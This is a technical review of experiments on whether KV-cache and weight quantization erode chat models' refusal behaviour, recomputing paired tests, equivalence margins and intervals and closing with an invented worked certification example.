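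The paired formula from earlier doesn't work either when changes are this rare, so an exact calculation is better. If the draft caused only losses, a two-sided test would need at least six of them to reach significance. With 468 safety prompts, a true loss of about 1.7 points would produce that many 80 percent of the time. The experiment was therefore more than four times as sensitive as Kadadekar says.

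The counts also support an equivalence claim that the paper doesn't make. Under typical acceptance, no pair of models could have had more than three losses. With three losses in 468 prompts, the exact upper limit on the loss is 1.7 points, so each pair passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin on the safety prompts as a whole. This result applies only to a mix of prompts like the test's, in which harmful requests and jailbreaks make up less than half of the safety questions.

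As a positive control, Kadadekar uses published results from Wang and colleagues, who modified speculative decoding to make models safer. Those results show that Cohen's h rises when safety changes a lot. But Wang and colleagues used different models, prompts and scoring, and measured a gain in safety, so their results don't show whether Kadadekar's prompts and scorer would detect a loss.

### Equivalence tests with the wrong verdicts

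Kadadekar also ran 27 equivalence tests on separate groups of prompts, with a margin of 3 points, and reports that 25 passed. Some of those passes can't be right, because the set of questions about common falsehoods has only 50 prompts, too few to show equivalence within 3 points even if no score changes.

A later comparison, between two 16-bit number formats, has a clearer error. For one Qwen model, the safe-response rate on jailbreaks was 40.8 percent in one format and 43.5 percent in the other, and Kadadekar marks this 2.7-point difference as a pass. To pass, the whole 90 percent interval would have to stay within 3 points, so it could extend less than 0.3 points beyond the estimate. Even if every change were in the same direction, an interval that narrow would take about 7,900 prompts, and the set has 120. The software seems to have checked only whether the observed difference was below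 3 points.

Kadadekar's program for other evaluators takes only the number of prompts and the number of safe replies in each run. These totals don't show which prompts changed, so the program can't run a paired test. In the paper's example, the model refuses 79 of 100 AdvBench requests both with and without speculative decoding, and the verdict is equivalence within 3 points. An interval for the difference calculated from the totals alone would extend 9.5 points in each direction. The exact bound would support the verdict if no score changed, but not if the model lost even one refusal.

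The two failures, on the general-knowledge and science questions, are probably mistakes too. In both comparisons, as mentioned earlier, the Wald interval collapsed. Kadadekar attributes this to both runs scoring 100 percent, but *KV-Cache Quantization x Safety* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that two of the same three models scored between 52 and 74 percent on the same kinds of questions. The interval more likely collapsed because no score changed. If so, the exact bounds are 1.0 points for the 285 general-knowledge questions and 1.5 points for the 200 science questions, so both comparisons should have passed.

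### An FP8 cache on three small models

*KV-Cache Quantization x Safety* is Technical Report 145, the first of the FP8 studies. Kadadekar ran Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B with a 16-bit cache and then with an FP8 cache, leaving the weights in 16 bits. The study has 24,054 records, but the main comparison uses 1,003 prompts per model, of which 518 test safety. The other records come from varying the context length, batch size and preceding conversation.

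Here are the safety results, with Wald intervals calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Losses (b) | Gains (c) | McNemar p-value | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 17 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.6-point gain to 2.0-point loss |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 18 | 14 | 0.60 | 1.0-point gain to 2.6-point loss |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 | 35 | 0.31 | 0.9-point gain to 4.8-point loss |

Both Llama models pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, but the Qwen model doesn't. Kadadekar estimates that Qwen loses 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.9, which is worse than the estimate in the table. The two estimates should agree, and may differ because some answers to the questions about falsehoods seem to have received half marks.

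Qwen's observed loss was 3.09 points, and the margin was 3. With this much noise, Qwen would have passed only if the observed loss had been below about 0.2 points, so it missed by nearly 3 points. Kadadekar says it missed by only 0.09 points, which is the difference between the observed loss and the margin. Over the whole study, 9 of 22 equivalence tests passed.

The power analysis has the same fault as the one for speculative decoding. Kadadekar gives a minimum detectable effect of 4.5 points for the main comparison, which is what the unpaired formula gives for all three models pooled. The paired formula gives 3.1 points for each Llama model and 4.8 for Qwen. Kadadekar also writes that every comparison had 80 percent power and concludes that the null results are real. But every test has 80 percent power to detect its own minimum detectable effect, however small the study.

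### Thirteen lost refusals

In two of the five groups of safety prompts, some of Qwen's replies went from safe to unsafe with the FP8 cache and none went the other way. On AdvBench, six of 100 replies became unsafe, lowering the safe-response rate from 98 to 92 percent. On 50 requests based on JailbreakBench, seven became unsafe, lowering the rate from 74 to 60 percent. In the other three groups, 32 replies became unsafe and 35 became safe, which hid most of the effect in the overall result.

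Kadadekar calls the pattern on AdvBench the strongest negative signal in the main comparison but says the numbers are too small to be significant. If losses and gains were equally likely, 13 changes would all go the same way once in 4,096 cases. That p-value is too low to take literally, because the two sets stand out only once the results are known. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the five groups of prompts, and three models, which makes 93 possible combinations. Multiplying the p-value by 93 still gives only 0.02.

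The accuracy results also suggest that the FP8 cache affected Qwen. On the 485 knowledge and science questions, 70 answers went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points (p = 0.0018). This was the only significant result in six tests, and Kadadekar says that is consistent with chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, however, because the p-value is still only 0.011 when multiplied by six to correct for the number of tests.

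Qwen's lost refusals may instead be refusals that the main comparison missed, because it relied on a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Reading the 13 pairs of replies could settle this. Until someone does, the study supports a 3-point margin for the two Llama models and leaves Qwen's safety in doubt.

### Longer contexts and conversations

Kadadekar expected rounding errors in the cache to build up as the context grew, and tested this by putting 256 to 2,048 tokens of harmless text before the safety prompts for the two Llama models. The difference between the caches didn't grow steadily. For the 3B model, FP8 lowered the safe-response rate by 3.4 points at 512 tokens and raised it by 4.8 points at 1,024. These results are evidence against a large effect that grows with context length, up to 2,048 tokens.

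In another test, each of 100 conversations had four harmless turns followed by a harmful request. None of the 3B model's scores for the harmful request changed. The 1B model had five losses and one gain, which lowered its safe-response rate from 97 to 93 percent. The 90 percent interval for that drop is about 0 to 8 points, so the result is inconclusive. Kadadekar recommends repeating the test with at least 400 conversations.

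Over-refusal may also have changed on the harmless turns. The 1B model refused 20 percent of the fourth turns with the FP8 cache and none with the 16-bit cache. But Kadadekar built the conversations from a few templates, and the 3B model refused exactly 60 percent of the fourth turns with both caches. Five different texts, each appearing 20 times, would give rates like 0, 20 and 60 percent. The 20 new refusals may therefore be one changed reply repeated in 20 conversations, which would be much weaker evidence of a change than 20 new refusals in 100 independent requests.

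### Four standard test sets

For Technical Report 149, Kadadekar repeated the FP8 comparison on the same three models with four published test sets. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, JailbreakBench has 100 and StrongREJECT has 313. XSTest has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. Kadadekar found equivalence within 3 points for all 12 pairings of model and test set. Of 3,537 pairs of scores, 12 were losses and 15 were gains.

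The evidence on plainly harmful requests is strong. Excluding HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, only one of 2,731 pairs changed, from safe to unsafe. The pairs come from about 913 different requests, and even if each request counts only once, the upper limit on the loss is about half a percentage point. However, the models had refused all of these requests with the 16-bit cache. They also refused most of XSTest's harmless requests. Qwen answered only 24 percent, and the two Llama models answered 40 and 45 percent. A model this cautious could become noticeably more willing to help and still refuse a blunt request for something dangerous.

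Kadadekar's stated sensitivity is also wrong, by a wider margin. The paper gives minimum detectable effects of 14 to 28 points, calculated as 2.80/√n. This is the paired formula with a discordance rate of 100 percent, which assumes that every score changes. In the comparison with the most changes, 11 of 403 scores changed, and the paired formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.3 points. The "blind spot" that Kadadekar warns of, for effects between 3 and 14 points, results from assuming the 100 percent rate.

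The over-refusal results don't hold up as well. Kadadekar warns that combining XSTest's harmless and harmful requests would be a "methodological error", and reports the rates separately. But the equivalence tests combine them. The 200 harmful requests never change score, so they shrink any difference on the harmless ones by almost half. Here are the results for the harmless requests alone, with Tango's intervals for the two models whose scores changed and the exact bound for the other:

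| Model | Harmless requests scored | Newly refused | Newly answered | 90 percent interval for refusals | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 187 | 0 | 4 | 0.7-point to 4.7-point fall | Not shown |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 184 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 points either way | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 204 | 7 | 4 | 1.3-point fall to 4.5-point rise | Not shown |

Only one of the three models passes on over-refusal. Nothing in the data suggests serious harm, but there are too few prompts to certify the other two.

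Another weakness is that Kadadekar dropped a pair when the judges couldn't settle on a label for one of its replies, which removed 252 of 3,789 pairs. Of these, 244 came from harmless XSTest requests or requests for copyrighted text, the two categories where nearly all the changes occurred. An ambiguous reply is more likely to come from a model that is close to changing its answer, so the missing pairs may have changed more often than the scored ones.

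### The same requests scored differently

The first two FP8 studies had different results on JailbreakBench. In the first, Kadadekar found that the FP8 cache lowered Qwen's safe-response rate by 14 points on 50 requests. In the second, Kadadekar found no change on the full set of 100, which is supposed to contain those 50. Kadadekar attributes the difference to the first study's small sample and to a different set of judges.

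With the 16-bit cache, Qwen's safe-response rate was 74 percent in the first study and 100 percent in the second. Both studies used the same model, the same version of vLLM and greedy decoding. If the requests were also the same, the replies should have been nearly identical, and sample size can't explain the difference. Either the requests were worded differently or the scorers rated the same replies differently.

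The second study found evidence of a scoring problem. Two language models acting as judges marked every JailbreakBench reply as a refusal, but the phrase-matching program scored about 21 percent of the replies differently. The first study used that kind of program, so some of the seven refusals Qwen lost on JailbreakBench were probably changes of wording. The six it lost on AdvBench are still unexplained, because the second study didn't include that set.

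### Many serving settings, few new prompts

Technical Report 152 tests combinations of serving settings, a design Kadadekar calls a serving-state factorial. On harmful requests, none of the 8,976 pairs changed score. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit on the discordance rate would be 0.03 percent. But the same requests recur under different settings, so the number of different requests matters more. If there were 500, for example, the upper limit would be 0.6 percent. The baseline replies were also safe in every pair, so the same doubt remains about whether the requests were hard enough to expose damage.

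On XSTest, 133 of 11,778 pairs changed, with an odds ratio of 1.88 and a p-value of about 0.0004. In Technical Report 149, Kadadekar calculates the odds ratio for paired data as (b + 0.5)/(c + 0.5), where b and c count the pairs that changed in each direction. If the factorial uses the same formula, only a split of 87 losses and 46 gains gives 1.88. The net loss is then 41 pairs, or 0.35 points, with a 90 percent interval of 0.19 to 0.51 points. This change is detectable but well inside a 3-point margin. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more dangerous, because a loss on XSTest can be a newly refused harmless request.

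The repeated prompts weaken the evidence for a change more than the evidence for equivalence. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so each one must appear about 26 times on average. If the correlation between results for the same prompt is above about 0.09, the p-value for the change rises above 0.05. But even if the correlation were 1, so that repeats added no information, the interval would run from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.2, and the certificate would still hold.

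The 2.99-point spread between settings, from the same study, still needs an interval. Noise tends to widen the gap between the largest and smallest of several estimates, so the true spread may be smaller than 2.99 points. The evaluator could check this by bootstrapping over whole prompts and recalculating the spread in each sample.

### Batch size and misread refusals

In the first FP8 study, Kadadekar also varied the batch size, sending one, four or eight requests at a time to the two Llama models. With the 16-bit cache, the larger batches lowered the safe-response rate by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Using the FP8 cache as well changed this effect by at most 0.8 points. Kadadekar concludes from p-values of 0.98 and above that the two changes don't make each other worse. Those p-values come from an analysis of variance that treated the replies as separate samples, although the prompts were the same.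 The observed effects are small, but Kadadekar gives no interval that would rule out a combined effect of 3 points.

Scoring errors can account for much of an apparent safety change. In Kadadekar's study of batch size, described earlier, the reviewer confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes, or 27 percent (95 percent Wilson interval, 18 to 39 percent). If the same share applied to Qwen's 80 changed scores in the FP8 study, only about 14 to 31 would be real.

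Reading the flagged replies can't reveal changes that the scorer missed, so people should also read a random sample of the pairs it scored as unchanged. If they found no missed changes in 300 such pairs, the share of missed changes among all pairs scored as unchanged would probably be below 1 percent.

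## Experiments that found a loss of safety

Other experiments have found large losses of safety under settings that look much like Kadadekar's. The most alarming results come from Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, storing the cache at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. Qwen-2.5-7B began to lose its refusals at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of them until 2 bits.

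Most of these experiments simulated the quantized cache. The code rounded each token's keys and values to a low-bit grid, converted them straight back to 16 bits and passed them to ordinary attention code. The model's weights stayed in 16 bits. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance.

### From lost refusals to a net difference

Xu and colleagues mainly measure the conditional flip rate, which is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. This rate doesn't count replies that change from compliance to refusal, so it can be high even when the overall refusal rate has barely changed.

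Their best-known result is that Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and engineers often use it to check a quantized model. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench before the change, and it stopped refusing 50 of those afterwards. But it refused 322 requests in total after the change, so it must have started refusing 44 others. The net loss is 6 refusals, or 1.2 percentage points.

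The same arithmetic works for other models. Here are the results for 4-bit caches on AdvBench, with Tango's intervals and a 3-point margin:

| Model | Conditional flip rate | Losses (b) | Gains (c) | Net difference | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 465 | 2 | 89.0-point loss | 86- to 91-point loss | Loss exceeds the margin |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 26 | 8 | 3.5-point loss | 1.7- to 5.4-point loss | Safety fell, perhaps by more than the margin |
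| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 50 | 44 | 1.2-point loss | 1.9-point gain to 4.3-point loss | Inconclusive |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 2.9 points either way | Equivalent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 4 | 11 | 1.3-point gain | 0.1- to 2.8-point gain | Equivalent |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1 | 2 | 0.2-point gain | 1.0-point gain to 0.5-point loss | Equivalent |

Yi is a better example than Mistral of a safety loss that perplexity doesn't reveal. Its perplexity also rose by 3 percent, but it had 26 losses and 8 gains, which gives a p-value of 0.002, or 0.02 after multiplying by eleven, the number of models. With a 3-bit cache, Yi had 96 losses and 6 gains, a net loss of 17 points, while its perplexity rose by 26 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse would be hard to miss, because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000.

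Mixtral passes the equivalence test even though it now complies with 40 requests that it used to refuse. It lost only 12 refusals with an 8-bit cache, so ordinary instability doesn't explain most of the 40. An operator who had also declared a limit on lost refusals, as suggested earlier, might well have rejected this change.

Some of the changed scores may be scoring errors. When people checked 200 replies, they found that WildGuard had correctly labelled 62 of 68 compliant replies and 126 of 132 refusals. If its errors on the two replies to a prompt were independent, they would account for about 60 of the 94 changes among Mistral's 520 scores. The errors are probably correlated, which would lower that estimate, but we can't tell by how much without reading the pairs of replies.

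The paper's main AdvBench table is the better source for repeating these conversions, because in a second table the refusal rates for Yi and two other models equal the original refusals minus those lost, without adding those gained. The paper also gives three different conditional flip rates for Mistral-Small-24B with a 2-bit cache, from 41.6 to 50.0 percent, without explaining why they differ.

### FP8 caches in vLLM

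Xu and colleagues also served Qwen-2.5-7B through vLLM with real FP8 caches, using 100 AdvBench requests. With E5M2, the coarser format, the model stopped refusing 30 of the 99 requests it had refused before, and it refused no new ones. The 90 percent interval for the net loss runs from 23 to 38 points, so this configuration fails a 3-point margin.

With E4M3, there were seven losses and one gain in 100 requests, a net loss of 6 points (interval 1.6 to 11.6). The mid-p McNemar test gives p = 0.039. This is evidence of a loss, but 100 requests are too few to show that the loss exceeds 3 points.

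For an operator using vLLM's ordinary FP8 option, the 6-point estimate is more relevant than the 30-point one, because Kübler and colleagues used E4M3 when they tested that option. SGLang's manual also recommends E4M3, although the paper calls E5M2 a standard deployment setting.

### Refusing the harmless and answering the harmful

Because XSTest contains both harmless and harmful requests, it shows whether a damaged model has merely become more willing or less willing to answer. In several models, both kinds of error rose together:

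| Model and cache | Perplexity, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Refusals of harmful requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.2, 5.4 | 7.2%, 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.4, 31 | 7.6%, 30.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 6.9, 62 | 17.2%, 58.0% | 30.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 2-bit | 5.3, 225 | 2.0%, 85.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.5, 45,000 | 4.8%, 97.2% | 60.4% |

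Llama's results show why over-refusal needs its own test. The same 3-bit cache raised Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench from 93.1 to 96.3 percent, so an operator who ran only AdvBench would have reported a small improvement in safety. But on XSTest, the model refused four times as many harmless requests as before.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simpler explanation is possible for the most damaged models, because a model with a perplexity of 45,000 probably writes nonsense, which WildGuard has to label as either refusal or compliance. If it tends to label nonsense as compliance when the request is harmful and as refusal when the request is harmless, the nonsense would count as both kinds of error.

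The human check doesn't settle whether the 4-bit cache made Qwen produce harmful replies or just garbled text. The reviewers were told to label garbled text as a refusal, yet the paper's human-checked flip rate for Qwen is 90.5 percent, almost the same as WildGuard's. The human-checked rates also can't be simple counts, because Llama's rate of 1.0 percent would require checking about 100 of its refusals, and the check covered only 200 replies from four models. A published sample of Qwen's replies would show which kind of reply the model gave.

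### Outlier channels and a 20-prompt diagnostic

To explain why models differ so much, Xu and colleagues start from a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Each cached key is a list of numbers, one per channel, and a few outlier channels vary much more than the rest. If all the channels share one scale, the outliers determine the size of the rounding step. Four bits allow 15 steps, so a range of 30 gives steps of 2, and a channel that varies by less than 1 may round to the same value every time. A model that relies on channels that vary so little to refuse could stop refusing and still predict ordinary text well.

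Giving each channel its own scale would prevent this. If the quiet channels have a tenth of the outliers' range, separate scales remove about 99 percent of the quiet channels' squared rounding error. But if refusal depends on the outlier channels, separate scales help little.

The diagnostic, Per-Channel Reduction, tests which of these is the case. The evaluator quantizes one layer at a time to 3 bits, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where quantization destroys the most refusals. The evaluator then quantizes that layer twice, with a shared scale and with one scale per channel, usually on 20 prompts:

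PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales)/(refusals lost with a shared scale)

If separate scales cut the losses from 20 to 5, PCR is 75 percent. A high PCR suggests using a separate scale for every 64 channels, and a low PCR suggests keeping the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. The evaluator also counts the sensitive layers, because protecting one or two won't help if the damage is spread over dozens.

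The repairs are the strongest evidence in the paper. Keeping Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers in 16 bits cut its conditional flip rate from 90.3 to 1.9 percent and used 7 percent more cache memory. Doing the same for two other layers, chosen by how much attention they received, left the rate at 88.9 percent. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, using one scale per 64 channels cut the rate from 92.0 to 2.7 percent. The diagnostic also picked a successful repair for OLMo-2, whose model family the researchers hadn't used to develop the diagnostic.

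The evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker. The paper describes the directions that matter for safety as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the rest of the model's activations. This range depends on the assumption that those directions carry a small share of the signal, and the values assumed for that share are the ones that would explain the results. In a more direct test, rounding errors were 8.2 times larger along the refusal direction in a model with low PCR than in one with high PCR, but the test compared only two models.

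PCR also doesn't determine the repair as clearly as the paper suggests. Qwen-2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B have similar PCRs, 54.5 and 50.0 percent, but got different repairs. Llama-3.1-8B has a PCR of 70 percent, yet in one test the repair chosen for it increased its lost refusals by 46 percent. No model had a PCR below 30 percent, so there is no clear example of the failure in which refusal depends on the outlier channels.

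Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, attributes the Qwen models' sensitivity to a fixed bias in the first layer's weights, which adds a large constant to the keys and uses up the range of a low-bit format. Reasoning models built on the Qwen2 family lost their accuracy under an FP8 cache, and keeping only that layer in BF16 restored it. A Llama model with the same reasoning training but without the bias didn't collapse. Zhang measured accuracy, not refusals, but Xu and colleagues traced Qwen's lost refusals to the same layer and found that rounding the keys alone caused at least 76 percent of the damage in eight of nine models.

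### Quantized weights

Studies of quantized weights have found effects on safety that differ in both direction and size. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared six models in up to nine formats, 51 combinations in all. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points while a measure of answer quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2 1B. Seven of the nine used a 4-bit method, either AWQ or GPTQ.

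By contrast, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. That isn't enough to certify the format with a 3-point margin. The published percentages imply about 220 requests, so 2.7 points is a net change of six refusals. If all six were lost refusals, the 90 percent interval for the drop in refusal rate would extend to 5.2 points.

The choice of scorer also affects some of these results. A 3-bit version of Llama-3.2 1B counts as one of the nine failures because its refusals fell by 13.6 points. But based on the labels from the study's main judge, no model in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold for a failure.

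Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found much less damage. They tested nine models in 16, 8 and 4 bits at six temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks tokens. This gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. With 4-bit weights, the share of attacks that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with, the share rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

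Temperature, by contrast, changed the average success rate only modestly but made the decisions of vulnerable models far less stable. The study's measure of instability reached 53 percent at the highest temperature. An operator could therefore pass a test of the average rate and still leave users able to get a harmful answer by asking again. Quantization and temperature mostly didn't worsen each other's effects. The study can't separate the effect of fewer bits from that of the quantization method, because its 8-bit versions used GPTQ and its 4-bit versions used AWQ.

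*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that 4-bit quantization made Qwen2.5-3B less safe and Llama-3.2-3B more cautious. Qwen was tested on 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied. The 4-bit version gave a harmful answer on 68 requests where the original didn't, and the reverse happened on 33. This is a net increase in harmful answers of 6.2 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval of about 3.3 to 9.1. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama complied 10.3 points less often than the original, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style.

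The study then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The researcher measured the rounding error in every weight, shuffled it or replaced it with random noise of equal size, and ran the models again. The resulting changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Doubling the real error roughly doubled each change it caused, and reversing its sign appeared to reverse the change. This is good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding matters, not just the number of bits. A quality check can also miss the problem, because half of Llama's real rounding error barely affected how well the model predicted text but cut its compliance by 5.8 points.

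Operators approximate activations as well as weights and caches. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven ways of approximating activations, including quantization, and reported consistent losses of safety across ten models.

### The long-context failure in vLLM

Kübler and colleagues, who repaired the fault on Hopper chips, measured whether the model could find a fact in a long text. They didn't test refusals, so their result is about capability. The fault matters here because the numbers in the cache didn't cause it.

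To compute attention, the chip multiplies each cached value by a weight and adds up the results, so the sum has one term for each token in the text. According to Nvidia's documentation, Hopper's 8-bit circuits keep these running totals in 32 bits, but in practice they lose precision when the sum is very long, such as at 128,000 tokens. Regularly moving the partial totals into true 32-bit storage restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

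The repair slows prompt processing on some models, and users can turn it off. Two operators could therefore run the same weights, FP8 format and vLLM version, and one operator's model could fail on long texts while the other's did not.

No experiment described here shows how such a failure affects refusals. Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of harmless text before AdvBench requests and found no steady trend between the text's length and the share of refusals lost. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost at least 91 percent of its refusals at every length, and Mistral-7B lost between 1.5 and 13.8 percent. Their longest texts were a sixteenth of the length at which the vLLM fault appeared.

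### Why the results differ

The FP8 results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In Kadadekar's first FP8 study, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost six refusals on 100 AdvBench requests. Qwen-2.5-7B had a net loss of the same size in Xu and colleagues' E4M3 test, which also used 100 requests. Kadadekar called the loss too small to be significant, while Xu and colleagues presented theirs as confirmation of a collapse. The Llama results also look similar in both, since Kadadekar's two Llama models passed a 3-point equivalence test and Xu and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B passes the same kind of test even with a simulated 4-bit cache.

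Several other differences have experimental explanations, because researchers changed one thing and held the rest nearly constant:

| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | E4M3 and E5M2 caches, Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM | Net loss of 6 points and 30 points |
| Scaling | One scale per token and KIVI (a separate scale for each key channel), 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B | Net loss of 89 points and 13 points |
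| Layer protection | First two layers in 4 bits and in 16 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% and 1.9% of refusals lost |
| Pattern of rounding | Real and shuffled errors of equal size, 4-bit weights | A consistent shift with the real error only |
| Attention arithmetic | Before and after the vLLM repair, 128,000 tokens | 13% and 89% accuracy (capability only) |
| Scorer | A model's labels and a person's, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B | Net loss of 6.2 points and 19.4 points |

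The last row comes from the study of 4-bit weights. Its judge missed many harmful replies that the length limit had cut off, but the person who labelled a sample of the pairs counted those as harmful. The human estimate has a wide 95 percent interval, from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Scorers disagreed even more in Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, where automated safety classifiers and language-model judges had a kappa of 0.013 on AdvBench, almost no agreement beyond chance.

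These studies only partly explain the effect of model family. Zhang's comparison with a Llama model supports the idea that the key bias caused the Qwen models' accuracy losses, but none of the studies removed the bias and measured refusals. The effect of size is still conjecture. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-72B kept its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B lost almost all of them, but the two models differ in more than size, and Kadadekar's much smaller Llama models did well with FP8.

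Prompt difficulty may explain why Kadadekar's second FP8 study found no change on plainly harmful requests, since the models had refused all of them with the original cache. An experiment could test this by running Qwen models of several sizes in vLLM with E4M3, with and without the first layer in 16 bits, on both studies' prompts. Scoring the same replies with both studies' scorers would separate the scorer's effect from the effects of other differences.

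### How far one certificate extends

A certificate for one model is little evidence about another, even in the same family. With identical 4-bit cache settings, Qwen-2.5-72B would stay within a 1-point margin on AdvBench, while Qwen-2.5-7B would exceed it by more than 80 points.

The name of a quantization method is also a poor guide to whether a model stays safe. Kadadekar found that an AWQ version of Llama-3.2 3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 22.7 points lower than the original's. In the study of matched rounding errors, another AWQ version of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts only 1.0 point more often, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 points less to 4.8 points more. The two studies used different prompts and scorers, so the difference in results may not come from the quantization. But an operator who deployed the first version because of the second result would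 have no evidence about the safety of the model in use.

Combinations of changes also need their own test. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B with speculative decoding and a 4-bit cache, and it refused none of their harmful requests. The system still accepted 23.5 percent of the draft model's tokens and ran at a plausible speed, so an operator watching only those figures would not have noticed the failure. Even with a 16-bit cache, the model refused only 12 of 19 requests with speculative decoding, compared with 18 of 19 without it. Under greedy decoding, the outputs with and without speculative decoding should match apart from rounding effects, so either the speculative decoding code had a fault or the scoring changed. A paired comparison of speculative decoding alone would have exposed the problem before anyone quantized the cache.

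## A worked certificate, from plan to published statement

The operator in this example and its figures are invented. It serves an 8-billion-parameter chat model and wants to move the KV cache from BF16 to FP8. It expects 200,000 requests for help committing fraud before its next evaluation and will accept at most 2,000 extra harmful answers, so its margin for lost refusals is 1 percentage point. On harmless requests, it will accept a change in the refusal rate of up to 3 percentage points in either direction.

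### The plan

The operator first runs a pilot with 500 fraud requests that it won't use again, and four scores change. The upper limit of the 95 percent Wilson interval for the discordance rate is 2.0 percent. At that rate, a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin needs 1,237 requests for 80 percent power. Over-refusal needs a two-sided test, which takes 476 harmless requests with a 3-point margin and an assumed discordance rate of 5 percent.

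Both counts assume that the new cache has no effect and that the scorer makes no mistakes. The operator isn't confident of either, so it plans for 2,000 fraud requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

Before the run, it deposits a dated plan with someone outside the company. The plan fixes:

- both serving states in full, where the old one is the state in which the model passed its original safety tests
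- the prompts, their format and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation)
- the margins, the 5 percent significance level and the use of Tango's interval
- the scorer, and a human check that will correct the margins for its errors
- the highest discordance rates the operator expects, and the minimum detectable effects (MDEs) they imply, which are 0.9 points for fraud and 2.0 for harmless requests
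- a rule that the operator retries a missing reply once and then counts it against the new state
- a baseline repeat and a positive control, with the result that the control must give
- what the operator will do if the evaluation fails or is inconclusive.

The prompt format is on the list because it can affect scores as much as quantization does. Zhuang and colleagues laid out the same MMLU questions in three ways, and accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points between layouts. The largest effect of 4-bit weights in their pilot was 3.2 points. They used only 50 questions per layout, so a 2-point difference is a single answer, but a 10-point difference is large enough to take seriously.

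### The results

Under the new cache, the model complies with 14 fraud requests that it used to refuse and refuses 8 that it used to answer. The safe-response rate falls by 0.30 points, from 96.0 to 95.7 percent. On the harmless requests, the model newly refuses 30 and newly answers 22, so its refusal rate rises by 0.8 points.

The table gives the upper 95 percent limit on the loss of safety for the fraud requests and the 90 percent interval for the harmless ones. The second row shows a smaller evaluation the operator might have run instead.

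| Evaluation | Wald | Tango | Exact bound on losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fraud requests, b = 14, c = 8 | 0.69 points | 0.72 points | 1.09 points |
| 200 fraud requests, b = 2, c = 1 | 1.92 points | 2.54 points | 3.11 points |
| 1,000 harmless requests, 30 newly refused, 22 newly answered | 0.4-point fall to 2.0-point rise | 0.4-point fall to 2.0-point rise | Not applicable |

Before comparing these limits with the margins, the operator has to allow for scoring errors. People read 1,250 fraud replies from each state without seeing the scores. They judge 50 replies unsafe in each state, and the scorer caught 48 of each 50. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 2,400 safe replies. The lower ends of the Wilson intervals are 90 percent for sensitivity and 99.5 percent for specificity, which reduces the 1-point margin to 0.90. Tango's limit of 0.72 is still below that, so this test passes.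 A similar check reduces the 3-point margin for harmless requests to 2.8, and that test also passes.

The change would have failed under the exact bound, which does not count the eight gains. With 2,000 requests, that bound allows at most 12 losses even at the full 1-point margin. The operator can convincingly set that result aside only because it had already named Tango's interval in the plan.

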